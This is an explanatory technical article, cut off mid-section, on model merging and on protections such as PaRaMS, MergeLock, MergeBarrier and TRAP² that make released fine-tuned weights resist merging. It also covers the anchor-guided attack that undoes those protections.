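# Training released model weights to resist merging while they still work on their own

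## How fine-tuned weights are merged, and what it means to resist it

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training. It works mainly for models that began as copies of the same pretrained network. For example, someone can download a model tuned for mathematics and another tuned for medical questions, add or average their corresponding weights, and often get a single model that can do some of both. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Not Merge My Model!* that the calculation needs neither training data nor powerful hardware.

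A publisher who releases weights can't control whether others merge them. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for a way to change that by producing weights that work normally when run as published but fail when combined with other weights. The person who tries to combine them is called the merger.

### Fine-tuning, updates and adapters

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a public pretrained model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the job they care about. If W₀ is the base model's weights and W is the fine-tuned weights, the update is the difference ΔW = W − W₀. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) calls this difference a task vector, and both names are in use.

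A publisher can release the full set of new weights (a checkpoint), and anyone who also has the base model can then recover the update by subtraction. Or the publisher can release the update alone, usually in a compressed form that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It leaves W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

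W = W₀ + s·BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A square weight matrix with 12,288 rows, as in the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 between them. By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Users can keep such a file, called an adapter, separate and swap it for another, or they can add the product BA to W₀ permanently, after which the model runs exactly as fast as any other fine-tuned model.

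The number s is the scale. At s = 1, the model is the one the publisher intended. At s = 0.5, every weight change from fine-tuning is halved. At s = 0, only the base model remains, and its accuracy on a task is called the zero-shot accuracy. LoRA software also multiplies BA by a constant during training. The published update already includes that constant, and s multiplies the result. Standalone use means running the base model with one update at s = 1 and nothing else added.

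### Adding updates together

Most merging methods come down to one formula:

W_merged = W₀ + s₁·ΔW₁ + s₂·ΔW₂ + … + s_N·ΔW_N

*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both full checkpoints and adapters, since an adapter's product BA is also a ΔW. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives a different result from averaging the products, because the product of the two averages contains cross terms such as B₁A₂ that belong to neither adapter.

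Plain averaging is the simplest method: take the mean of the N checkpoints, weight by weight.

Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, adds the updates and multiplies the sum by a single scale. The person merging the models picks the scale by trying several values on held-out data. The method can also subtract an update. The same researchers trained an update on toxic comments and subtracted it from the language model GPT-2 Large, which cut the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 0.8%.

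TIES is meant to stop updates from cancelling each other out. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) describes the method as first keeping only the largest changes in each update and resetting the rest to zero. For each weight, TIES then finds the dominant direction, up or down, across the updates, discards changes in the other direction, and averages the remaining ones.

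DARE deletes a random share of the changes in each update and scales up the rest to compensate. Someone merging models can then combine the updates with TIES or task arithmetic.

A toy model with three weights shows what the formula does. P and Q are two updates to the same base.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Update P | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
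| Update Q | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Base plus P | 1.4 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Base plus Q | 1.2 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Plain average of the two models | 1.3 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Task arithmetic at s = 0.8 | 1.48 | 2.32 | −1.32 |

In the plain average, weight 1 sits 0.3 above the base, which is half of P's +0.4 plus half of Q's +0.2. The same holds in the other two columns. Both models contain the whole of W₀, so averaging leaves W₀ as it was and halves each update. For N models the algebra is just as short:

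(1/N)·[(W₀ + ΔW₁) + … + (W₀ + ΔW_N)] = W₀ + (1/N)·ΔW₁ + … + (1/N)·ΔW_N

Averaging N updates therefore sets every scale to 1/N. In an average of eight models, each update is applied at an eighth of the strength its publisher intended. Jang and colleagues' protection, TRAP², uses this by training an update to work only at s = 1.

TIES treats the toy numbers differently. If it keeps the two largest changes in each update, it drops Q's +0.2 at weight 1. At weight 2 the updates have opposite signs, so it keeps Q's larger +0.6 and drops P's −0.2. This leaves +0.4, +0.6 and −0.4, each from only one update, and whoever is merging the models then chooses a scale for all three.

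Merging does not always shrink the updates, though. Hitit and colleagues ran task arithmetic on up to twelve language models at once, with every update at full strength. Each update then has s = 1, as it does in standalone use, and the only difference is that the other updates are present. A protection that depends on scale must also work in this case.

### Why the arithmetic works

It is a little surprising that merging works. A network's output depends on its weights in a very non-linear way, so averaging the weights of two good networks won't necessarily produce a good one. If the two were trained from different bases, it usually doesn't, unless whoever merges them first works out which of their units correspond.

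Models fine-tuned from one base are a special case, because they all start at the same point. Picture a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights and the height is the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. Pretraining leaves the base model in a broad valley. Fine-tuning, on the account that Li and colleagues give, moves a model around inside that valley without taking it out, so its siblings end up in the same low region, the shared basin. A straight line from one sibling to another then stays low the whole way. In symbols, the loss at

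(1 − t)·W_P + t·W_Q

remains small for every t between 0 and 1. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, a mode being a low point in the landscape. Every point on the line is itself a merge, with scales 1 − t and t, and plain averaging of two models picks the midpoint.

The basin also explains why ordinary updates still work when scaled down. Scaling one update from s = 1 towards s = 0 just moves the model back towards the base. Jang and colleagues multiplied each of their unprotected adapters for eight image tasks by 1/N, and accuracy stayed fairly stable as N grew.

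Low loss along the line only partly explains why merging works, because a merged model's skills also have to avoid interfering with each other. Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between their updates for eight image tasks and found them close to perpendicular. The main exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. Adding an update perpendicular to another doesn't change how far the model has moved in the other's direction, which probably limits the interference. In their tests, combining two updates kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models on average, and the best combination of all eight kept 91.2%.

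All of this depends on a common base, which *Model Merging* (2026) treats as a basic requirement but which is easy to miss in practice. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked 80 adapters found through search on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Only six were usable with the base specified in the search. Of those that loaded, 66% targeted a different base and another 18% contained almost no change. Many of the mismatched adapters would presumably work well on their own base, so the figures point to careless merging more than to bad adapters. Still, many merges fail even when nobody has protected the weights against merging.

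Merging also improves public language models less than the image results suggest. Hitit and colleagues took four open language models, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, and tested merges of those versions on sixteen benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than one percentage point on average, and TIES stayed close to the base model's performance. They were testing whether merging many overlapping models produces a better general model. Someone who wants one particular skill from a merge has an easier task, and Hitit and colleagues cite earlier work in which merged models kept much of the original models' abilities.

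### How common merging is, and who would want to prevent it

Merged models are a small fraction of the models people share. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, reconstructed the family tree of models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026 and found 14,455 merged models among the 685,139 with a usable record of descent, or about 2%. This figure is rough. It includes models such as Eagle2.5, which joins an image encoder to a language model and so is not a merge in the sense used here. It also excludes every model whose uploader did not name its parents, and fewer than 30% of models on the site have a named parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

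Merged models also account for a small share of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, looked at the most-downloaded models and put the merged share of downloads at 3.8% in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in the part of 2025 they covered. Still, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some merges have reached the top of public leaderboards. There is also plenty to merge, since Wei and colleagues counted 270,177 adapters. Companies that merge models for their own use need not upload the results, so nobody knows how much merging happens in private.

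The case for resisting merging starts with licences. Li and colleagues point to models released under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-ND, which lets people use a work but not commercially. A free rider can merge such a model into a commercial product at almost no cost. Watermarks, the hidden signals that let a publisher recognise a copy, may not survive the merge, so the publisher may never find out. As a precedent for this kind of misuse, Li and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 court case about ordinary open-source software. They are mostly predicting a threat rather than documenting known thefts.

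There is better evidence that licence terms get lost when people derive new models from released ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined about 320,000 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. The licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For instance, the licence of Google's Gemma models lists forbidden uses, but their derivatives most often switched to the Apache or MIT licence, which have no such list. The count covers derived models in general, and a changed licence doesn't prove a breach. Still, the results suggest that many people overlook licence text, which is a problem for publishers who rely on it alone.

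*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds credit and privacy to the motives. Someone who merges models can pass off another person's work as new, or can use a maliciously trained model in a merge to extract personal information that another model learned in training. Several of these papers also discuss safety. Merging can weaken the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a publisher might prefer a merged model that doesn't work to one that no longer refuses them.

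### What a protected update has to do

Jang and colleagues ask two things of a protected update, which they write ΔW*. One is standalone utility. The loss of W₀ + ΔW* must be low, so that a person who uses the release as intended notices nothing wrong. The other is unmergeability:

L_merged(ΔW*) ≫ L_merged(ΔW′)

Here L_merged is the loss of the merged model, and ΔW′ is an unprotected update for the same task that works about as well alone as the protected one. The merger combines each of the two updates separately with the same partners, using the same method.

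The definition compares the protected update with ΔW′, an equally good unprotected one, to isolate the effect of the protection. A badly trained update would also spoil a merge, and an eight-way merge loses accuracy even when every update in it is sound. The sign ≫ means "much greater than" but sets no threshold, so how much worse the protected merge must perform is a matter of judgement. Whoever merges the weights also chooses the method, so a test can only show resistance to the methods its designers tried.

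Wang and colleagues are stricter about standalone use and require the protected model to perform exactly as it did before. Their method can meet this requirement because it rearranges the weights after training, in pairs of changes that cancel out, so the model's function stays the same. A method that works through training can only match the original performance closely.

Whether a model resists merging also depends on how hard someone tries to merge it. Li and colleagues assume that this person can inspect every published weight, has the base model, and has read the papers describing the defence, but lacks the data and computing power to train a comparable model. Under these assumptions, a defence fails if it relies on the person not knowing how it works.

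Tests of these protections report two quantities that are easy to confuse. The publisher can use accuracy on the protected task to judge whether the person merging the models obtained the skill. That person can use average accuracy over all the merged tasks to judge whether the combined model works well. Suppose someone merges eight updates, one of them protected, and accuracy on the protected task falls from 90% to 10% while accuracy on the other seven stays the same. The protection has worked, yet the average drops by only ten points. In an eight-way merge, a single task can't lower the average by more than 12.5 points, so any larger drop means that the protected update has also reduced accuracy on other people's tasks, which is called collateral damage. Jang and colleagues report accuracy on the protected task, accuracy on the partner's task and the average separately when they merge pairs,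 but their main comparison of eight-way merges gives only the average.

Raw accuracy has a further drawback, which is that the base model may already be fairly good at the task. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, define a measure called retention that allows for this:

retention = (merged accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (standalone accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)

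If the base model scores 40% on a task, the update alone brings it to 90%, and the merged model scores 65%, then half of the gain has survived and retention is 0.5. The percentages that Ilharco and colleagues give for their merges are higher because they divide the merged accuracy by the fine-tuned accuracy without subtracting the base model's accuracy from either. The smallest image model in their study averaged 48.3% before fine-tuning and 90.2% after it, so the base model would score about a half on their measure and zero on retention. Someone whose merged model has zero retention could have done the protected task just as well with the base model, which anyone can download.

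## Rearranging finished weights, and how the rearrangement is undone

The earliest protections against merging involved no training. In 2025, three research groups introduced PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier, which make paired changes to the weights of a finished fine-tuned model. The changes in each pair cancel out, so the model's outputs stay the same. Anyone who averages the changed weights with another model's gets nonsense. In 2026, a fourth group used the public base model to undo all three methods, two almost completely and the third largely.

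### Changes that cancel out

All three methods apply to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

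Attention has several heads working side by side. Each head turns a token's vector x into a query, x·W_Q, and a key, x·W_K. It then multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, which sets how much information passes between them. The score depends on the two matrices only through their product, W_Q·W_Kᵀ. A publisher can therefore pick any invertible matrix R, replace W_Q with W_Q·R and replace W_K with W_K·R^(−T), where R^(−T) is the transposed inverse of R:

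(W_Q·R)·(W_K·R^(−T))ᵀ = W_Q·R·R⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

The head also computes a value, x·W_V, for each token. It sums the values, weighted by the scores, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O. If the publisher replaces the two matrices with W_V·R and R⁻¹·W_O, R and R⁻¹ cancel in the same way. The publisher can use a different R for this pair.

An example with single numbers shows why this ruins a merge. Suppose the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3, so their product is 6. The publisher multiplies the query weight by 10 and divides the key weight by 10, giving 20 and 0.3, whose product is still 6. If someone then averages the rearranged pair with the original pair, the query weight becomes 11 and the key weight becomes 1.65. Their product is 18.15, about three times too large, even though the two merged models compute exactly the same thing.

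The MLP allows less freedom. Its first matrix feeds a set of hidden neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and the second matrix combines the results. Multiplying by a general R would change the numbers going into the nonlinear function, and nothing afterwards could correct for that. Changing the order of the neurons is safe, though, as long as the publisher reorders both matrices and the first layer's biases to match:

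W₁ → P·W₁, b₁ → P·b₁, W₂ → W₂·Pᵀ

P is a permutation matrix, so it only reorders the neurons. Afterwards, neuron 5 in the protected model might have the function that neuron 812 has in every other model from the same base, and a merge averages unrelated neurons.

A merger who subtracts the base weights from a rearranged matrix gets a strange update:

(W₀ + ΔW)·R − W₀ = W₀·(R − I) + ΔW·R

The term W₀·(R − I), where I is the identity matrix, distorts the whole base model and is unrelated to the publisher's task. It is usually much larger than ΔW, and it enters the merge along with the skill that the person merging wanted, so merging a rearranged model tends to destroy the partner models' performance on their tasks too.

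Many current language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2, restrict the choice of R because they use rotary position encoding to keep track of word order. Before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates each of them by angles that depend on the token's position. These rotations come between W_Q·R and W_K·R^(−T), so R cancels only if applying it before or after them makes no difference. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing weights in fewer bits, shows that if R is itself a rotation, it can only turn the coordinates two at a time, within the same pairs that the position encoding uses. This leaves 64 free angles in a head with 128 coordinates, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the restriction applies only to the query and key matrices, so any invertible R still cancels between W_V and W_O.

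### What the three methods change

The first method, PaRaMS, introduced in *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025), rearranges both parts of each layer. In the MLP, it reorders the neurons to put the weights as far as possible from the base model's. In attention, R is diagonal, so it only stretches or shrinks each coordinate, by factors drawn at random for every head. The process took 57 seconds on ViT-B/32, a small image model, and about three minutes on the larger ViT-L/14.

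PaRaMS was tested on every pairing of seven image tasks. One pairing combined a model that recognises 196 types of car with a model that sorts satellite images into 45 kinds of scene. Without protection, the merged model scored 70.29% on cars and 94.24% on satellite scenes. With the car model protected, it scored 0.51% and 2.13%, about what guessing would give. The method also worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, where merges with a protected model produced images close to noise.

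Wang and colleagues argued that stretching coordinates doesn't move a model far enough. Their method, MergeLock, leaves the MLP unchanged and uses a more general R in attention, the product of a random matrix, a permutation and a diagonal scaling. In one model they measured, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights an average of 0.3 from the base, PaRaMS 20.1 and MergeLock 270.3. Someone merging the MergeLock version would therefore extract an update about 900 times as large as the one fine-tuning produced.

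In merges with seven different partners, this model's average accuracy was 78.1% without protection, 5.9% with PaRaMS and 3.8% with MergeLock. Both protected merges are useless, so the gap between them matters little. When Wang and colleagues varied the scale of the merge, accuracy stayed between about 2% and 5%. On the language model Flan-T5, almost every protected merge scored 0.0%. MergeLock also allows a kind of licensing, in which the publisher gives the matrices to chosen users, who can then restore the original weights and merge them normally.

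Li and colleagues designed MergeBarrier for large language models. It applies the same orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, to both the queries and the keys. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the change cancels when the queries are multiplied by the keys. They choose the matrix to push the merged weights as far as possible from the original ones. The furthest choice would flip the sign of every weight, which is easy to spot and reverse, so they flip only the directions that matter most.

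In the MLP, MergeBarrier replaces the nonlinear function with a polynomial approximation instead of rearranging the weights, and publishes the polynomial's coefficients in place of the second matrix. This changes the layer's structure and makes the model slightly inexact. A mathematics model based on LLaMA-2-13B scored 58.76% on school-level word problems before protection and 57.88% after, while the scores of an instruction-following model and a coding model barely changed.

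When Li and colleagues merged the mathematics model with the instruction-following model by task arithmetic, accuracy on the word problems was 62.17% without protection and 0.00% with it. Protection did less damage to merges of all three models using TIES and DARE, which scored 49.05% on the same problems without it and 13.81% with it. In these tests, the merger had already replaced the altered MLP layers with the base model's. Li and colleagues argue that recovering the original MLP weights from the coefficients is as hard as Learning With Errors, a problem that some modern encryption relies on. But a merger who uses the base model's MLP layers doesn't need to recover those weights. With only the MLP protected, the mathematics score in the two-model merge fell only to 56.12%, so MergeBarrier relies heavily on the rotation in attention.

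The proof that this rotation cancels leaves out position encoding. LLaMA-2 uses rotary position encoding, so the proof doesn't cover the model in the tests. The protected models kept their accuracy, so the code presumably uses a rotation that still cancels when the encoding is applied. If so, the publisher had far fewer rotations to choose from than the description of the method suggests.

### Why adapters need something else

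All of these cancellations require the publisher to control the whole matrix. Someone who releases only an adapter controls ΔW, while the user supplies W₀ from the public base model. That W₀ doesn't contain R, so nothing cancels the R in the adapter.

To extend the earlier example, suppose the base query weight is 2 and the base key weight is 3, and the adapter adds 0.1 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The fine-tuned product is 2.1 × 3.2 = 6.72. If the publisher multiplies the adapter's query part by 10 and divides its key part by 10, the adapter now adds 1.0 and 0.02. The user then gets 3.0 × 3.02 = 9.06 instead of 6.72, so the protected model is broken even without merging.

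The publisher could instead release the whole difference between the rearranged weights and the base, W₀·(R − I) + ΔW·R. This would work, but the difference generally wouldn't fit in an adapter, because the first term generally has a high rank and an adapter's two thin matrices can only store a low-rank update.

Jang and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to compare TRAP² with PaRaMS and MergeLock on adapters, so they had to build two substitutes for each method. One transforms ΔW by itself. The other rearranges the full matrix W₀ + ΔW and then finds the closest rank-16 adapter, which loses whatever doesn't fit in rank 16.

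Wei, Yu and Sakuma tested PaRaMS on adapters for LLaMA-2, using only the scaling. The protection was much weaker than with full fine-tuning. On a task of recognising emotions in text, it cut accuracy after merging from 97.6% to 21.4% for fully fine-tuned models, but only from 96.1% to 52.7% for adapters. Their description suggests that they scaled the adapter's two factors, B and A, in opposite directions. If so, the protection works only against someone who merges the B matrices and the A matrices separately, because multiplying each B by its own A before merging recovers the ordinary update.

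### Using the base model to find the rearrangement

A full checkpoint has a different weakness, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and anyone can download the base model. Someone who wants to merge the checkpoint can therefore search for the rearrangement that brings the protected weights closest to the base weights and apply it.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma tried this against their own method, PaRaMS. They merged a model for reading house numbers with models for six other tasks. Accuracy after merging was 84.13% without protection and 7.12% with PaRaMS, but rose to 80.32% when they reordered the protected model's neurons and rescaled its heads to match the base model. They then set a random 10% of the protected weights to zero to make matching harder. This reduced accuracy after matching and merging to 64.35%, and lowered standalone accuracy by about one point.

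They also considered distillation, in which the person merging trains a fresh copy of the base model on the protected model's answers instead of using its weights. This brought accuracy to 82.27%, and it should work against any protection that leaves the standalone model usable. But it requires suitable data, and on ViT-B/32 it took 3.8 hours, longer than the 2.6 hours needed to fine-tune the base model directly.

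Li and colleagues undid PaRaMS on LLaMA-2-13B with even simpler methods. They matched neurons by distance and estimated each scaling factor by dividing protected weights by base weights. In the merge of the mathematics and instruction-following models, this restored accuracy on the word problems to 59.60%, compared with 62.17% without protection.

MergeLock seemed safer than PaRaMS. When Wang and colleagues aligned a MergeLock-protected model with its merging partner, the average in the seven-partner test rose only from 3.8% to 5.4%, while a similar attempt on PaRaMS brought it to 77.8%. But they searched only rotations for MergeLock's R, and MergeLock also stretches and skews the coordinates, which no rotation can reverse. After the alignment, the query and key weights were still 237.5 away from the base. The test doesn't show whether a search over all matrices would succeed.

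Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) carried out that wider search in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. Their method, the Anchor-Guided Attack, uses the base model as its anchor. They found that the base weights W₀ are typically 100 to 1,000 times as large as the update ΔW, measured by the overall size of the matrix. A protected matrix W_p = (W₀ + ΔW)·R is therefore very nearly W₀·R, so any matrix that turns W_p back into W₀ must be close to R⁻¹.

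For attention, the attack finds the matrix T that makes W_p·T as close as possible to W₀. This is a least-squares problem, the same calculation that fits a line to a set of points, and it has an exact formula:

T = (W_pᵀ·W_p)⁻¹·W_pᵀ·W₀

The merger then uses W_p·T in place of W_p. The attack solves for each of the four attention matrices separately, so the merger doesn't need to know which protection the publisher used or which matrices it paired. (For W_O, where R acts from the left, the same calculation applies to the transposed matrix.)

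For the MLP, the attack measures the angle between the weights of each neuron in the protected model and each neuron in the base model. It then uses the standard Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching and puts the neurons back in the base model's order. MergeBarrier's polynomial layers have no order to restore, so the attack replaces them with the base model's MLP layers.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on merges in which only one model was protected. They repeated the test with each task's model as the protected one. The table gives the average score on the protected task when the models were merged by task arithmetic.

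| Model | Unprotected merge | Protection | Protected merge | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 67.23 | PaRaMS | 5.49 | 66.39 |
| | | MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 |
| | | MergeBarrier | 29.32 | 60.80 |
| ViT-L/14 | 84.58 | PaRaMS | 6.05 | 82.72 |
| | | MergeLock | 4.27 | 82.72 |
| | | MergeBarrier | 7.00 | 80.05 |
| GPT-2 | 68.79 | PaRaMS | 51.44 | 67.22 |
| | | MergeLock | 54.80 | 67.38 |
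| | | MergeBarrier | 50.69 | 59.86 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.10 | PaRaMS | 3.08 | 48.93 |
| | | MergeLock | 2.26 | 49.01 |
| | | MergeBarrier | 15.80 | 47.09 |

The attack recovers nearly all the merging performance lost to PaRaMS and MergeLock. On Qwen2-7B, the merge with a MergeLock-protected model scores 0.09 points below the merge with the unprotected model after the attack. The GPT-2 scores under protection look high because most of those tasks have only two possible answers, so a broken model still gets many answers right.

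Recovery from MergeBarrier is weaker, mainly because the attack loses everything the protected model learned in its MLP layers. On ViT-B/32, the recovered merge scores 6.4 points below the unprotected one. MergeBarrier was also the weakest protection on that model before the attack, probably because it leaves the value and output matrices unchanged.

Zeroing some of the weights had helped PaRaMS against its designers' own attack, but it helped much less here. The attack restored this version's accuracy to 64.98% on ViT-B/32. With all three protections applied at once, accuracy after the attack was 60.66%, about the same as with MergeBarrier alone.

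The attack also restores the merged model's accuracy on the other tasks. One MergeLock-protected model among eight had cut average accuracy over all eight tasks from 67.23% to 4.92%, and the attack brought it back to 67.17%. Someone merging models doesn't need to work out which ones are protected, because the attack can be run on all of them. When Guo and colleagues ran it on unprotected ViT-B/32 models, the models' average standalone accuracy stayed at 88.81%.

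### How much of the update comes back

Guo and colleagues support these results by proving that the error in each recovered attention matrix (its distance from the true fine-tuned matrix) is never larger than the update ΔW. Because the update is so small compared with the base weights, they conclude that the attack must be very accurate.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone merging models wants the update ΔW, not the base weights. The base matrix W₀ differs from the fine-tuned matrix by exactly ΔW, so a person who ignored the protected model and downloaded the base again would satisfy the bound without getting any of the publisher's work.

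The algebra in the proof gives a more useful answer than the bound does. Write W = W₀ + ΔW for the fine-tuned matrix, so that W_p = W·R. Putting this into the formula for T makes R disappear:

W_p·T = W·(Wᵀ·W)⁻¹·Wᵀ·W₀ = Π·W₀

Π is a projection. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the column space of W, which is everything one can build by adding up multiples of W's columns, and removes the rest. R only mixes the columns, so W_p has the same column space as W. Now substitute W₀ = W − ΔW. Projecting W onto its own column space leaves it unchanged, so

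W_p·T = W − Π·ΔW

The error is therefore Π·ΔW, the part of the update that lies in the column space of the protected matrix. The merger keeps the part outside that space. The result doesn't depend on R, so a more elaborate invertible R would make no difference. This also explains why the attack gives almost identical scores for PaRaMS and MergeLock.

A head with a single column of two weights shows both extremes. Suppose the fine-tuned column is (3, 4) and the publisher multiplies it by 10, giving (30, 40).

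If the base column is (2.6, 4.3), the update is (0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). The best T is 0.1, and the attack returns (3, 4), with the whole update intact. If the base column is instead (2.7, 3.6), the update is (0.3, 0.4), which is the same size but points the same way as (3, 4). The best T is 0.09, and the attack returns the base column, (2.7, 3.6), so the whole update is lost.

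Real attention heads are closer to the favourable case because they are narrow. The query matrix for one head of ViT-B/32 has 768 rows and 64 columns, so its column space covers 64 of 768 dimensions. If the update pointed in random directions, about 1/12 of it (measured by squared size) would fall inside that space, and the merger would keep the rest. In Qwen2-7B, where a head's query matrix has 3,584 rows and 128 columns, the loss would be about 1/28. Fine-tuning doesn't move weights in random directions, so the true losses could be larger.

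The column space of a full-rank square matrix is the entire space, so Π changes nothing, the error equals ΔW, and the attack returns the base weights exactly. In ViT-B/32, the query matrices of all twelve heads together form a 768-by-768 matrix. Guo and colleagues write their formula for "each projection matrix" without specifying that each head must be treated separately. Someone merging the model who applied the formula to the full matrix would get an attention layer with none of the fine-tuning.

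So the evidence that the attack recovers useful skills has to come from the experiments. The MergeLock results are less decisive than they look, because MergeLock doesn't change the MLP weights. Even if the attack had returned plain base weights for attention, the merged model would still have included the MLP part of the update.

MergeBarrier is a better test because there the MLP layers come from the base model and most of what remains of the publisher's update is in attention. The base version of ViT-B/32 averaged 48.3% on the same eight tasks in tests by Ilharco and colleagues. The merge after the attack on MergeBarrier averaged 60.80%, about 12 points higher, so a good part of the attention update must have survived. Retention, the share of the fine-tuning gain that survives a merge, is about 47% for the unprotected merge, about 45% for the merge after the attack on MergeLock, and about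 31% for the merge after the attack on MergeBarrier.

For MLP neurons, the mathematics is more favourable to the merger. Guo and colleagues prove that matching recovers the original order exactly if the update is less than half the size of the smallest change that reordering the base model's neurons could make. That smallest change comes from swapping the two most similar neurons, so a base model with two near-identical neurons might not meet the condition. But confusing those two neurons would do little harm to the merge.

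The attack on attention depends on the update being small, so Guo and colleagues propose Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning, which makes the attention update larger during training, before the publisher rearranges the weights. Their attack is also only partly successful against MergeGuard, another protection that acts during training. TRAP² doesn't rearrange the weights, so someone merging them has no R to find.

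## Training an update to work at only one strength

Jang and colleagues presented TRAP² at ICML in 2026. The publisher trains the update to perform well at scale s = 1 and badly at other scales, such as the 1/N used in a plain average of N models. The method doesn't depend on attention heads or on control of the full weight matrix, so it can be used on adapters as well as full checkpoints, and on networks that aren't transformers.

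### One training step

In ordinary fine-tuning, each step computes the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a little to reduce it. TRAP² adds a second loss. For an adapter, a step goes like this:

1. Compute the loss on the batch at W₀ + ΔW, the intended strength.
2. Draw a random scale s, uniformly from 0.05 to 0.95 and from 1.05 to 2.0.
3. Compute the loss on the same batch at W₀ + s·ΔW.
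4. Multiply this second loss by λ·w(s) and subtract it from the first.
5. Take a gradient step on the adapter to reduce the result.

Over many steps, training therefore tries to minimise

J = L(1) − λ·E[w(s)·L(s)]

where L(s) is the loss with the update at scale s, E is the average over the random scales, and λ sets how much the protection counts. With λ = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The weighting w(s) is 1/s in most of the experiments.

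Suppose the first loss is 0.40 and the second loss, measured at a random scale of 0.5, is 1.20. With λ = 0.01 and w(s) = 2, training minimizes 0.40 − 0.01 × 2 × 1.20 = 0.376. The second loss is subtracted, so the gradient step pushes it up.

Jang and colleagues chose 1/s because gradients shrink when the update is scaled down. Changing ΔW by a small amount changes W₀ + s·ΔW by s times that amount, so the gradient of L(s) contains a factor of s, which 1/s cancels exactly. They leave a gap from 0.95 to 1.05 because loss changes smoothly with scale, so no model can have a low loss at 1 and a very high one at 1.001.

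The average of 1/s over the permitted scales shows how large the penalty is:

[ln(0.95/0.05) + ln(2.0/1.05)] / 1.85 = (2.944 + 0.644) / 1.85 ≈ 1.94

The 1.85 is the combined length of the two intervals. If the loss were the same at all these scales, the penalty would have an effective weight of 1.94·λ, which is about 0.019 at λ = 0.01 and 0.0019 at λ = 0.001. Scales below 1 make up 49% of the draws but 82% of the total weight, so the objective mostly targets down-scaling.

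Raising the loss by 1 at every other scale thus offsets only a 0.019 increase in standalone loss, which probably helps the update stay accurate on its own. Even with so little weight, the second term can gain influence as training goes on. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero, so at first every scale gives the base model. The gradients of the two terms then point in opposite directions, and the first is at least 100 times as strong, so training begins as almost ordinary fine-tuning. As the model fits its task, the gradient at s = 1 fades. The loss is cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer), so the second term's gradient can stay large if the model is confidently wrong at other scales.

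Jang and colleagues used these settings on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, and on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Weights trained | w(s) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Adapter, rank 16 | 1/s | 0.01 or 0.001 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Whole image encoder | 1/s | 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter, rank 32 | 1/√s | 0.01 |

For Llama, the average of 1/√s is 1.23, so the effective weight is about 0.012. Where the table lists several values of λ, they chose one for each dataset using validation data, and they list this tuning as one of the method's limitations. In their adapter tests on ViT-B/32, computing a second loss made each step take 1.72 times as long on average and left peak memory almost unchanged.

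A full checkpoint has no separate adapter to scale. The publisher instead keeps a copy of the base weights and works out the update afresh at each step, as ΔW_t = W_t − W₀. The first loss uses the current weights W_t, and the second uses

W₀ + s·(W_t − W₀) = (1 − s)·W₀ + s·W_t

For s below 1, this point lies on the line between the base model and the current one, where ordinary fine-tuning keeps the loss low. TRAP² tries to make the loss high between the two models.

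### A ridge in a model with two weights

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how such a ridge can arise. Its score for the right answer is u·v, and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The model answers correctly when the score is positive. In the base model u = v = 1, so the score is 1.

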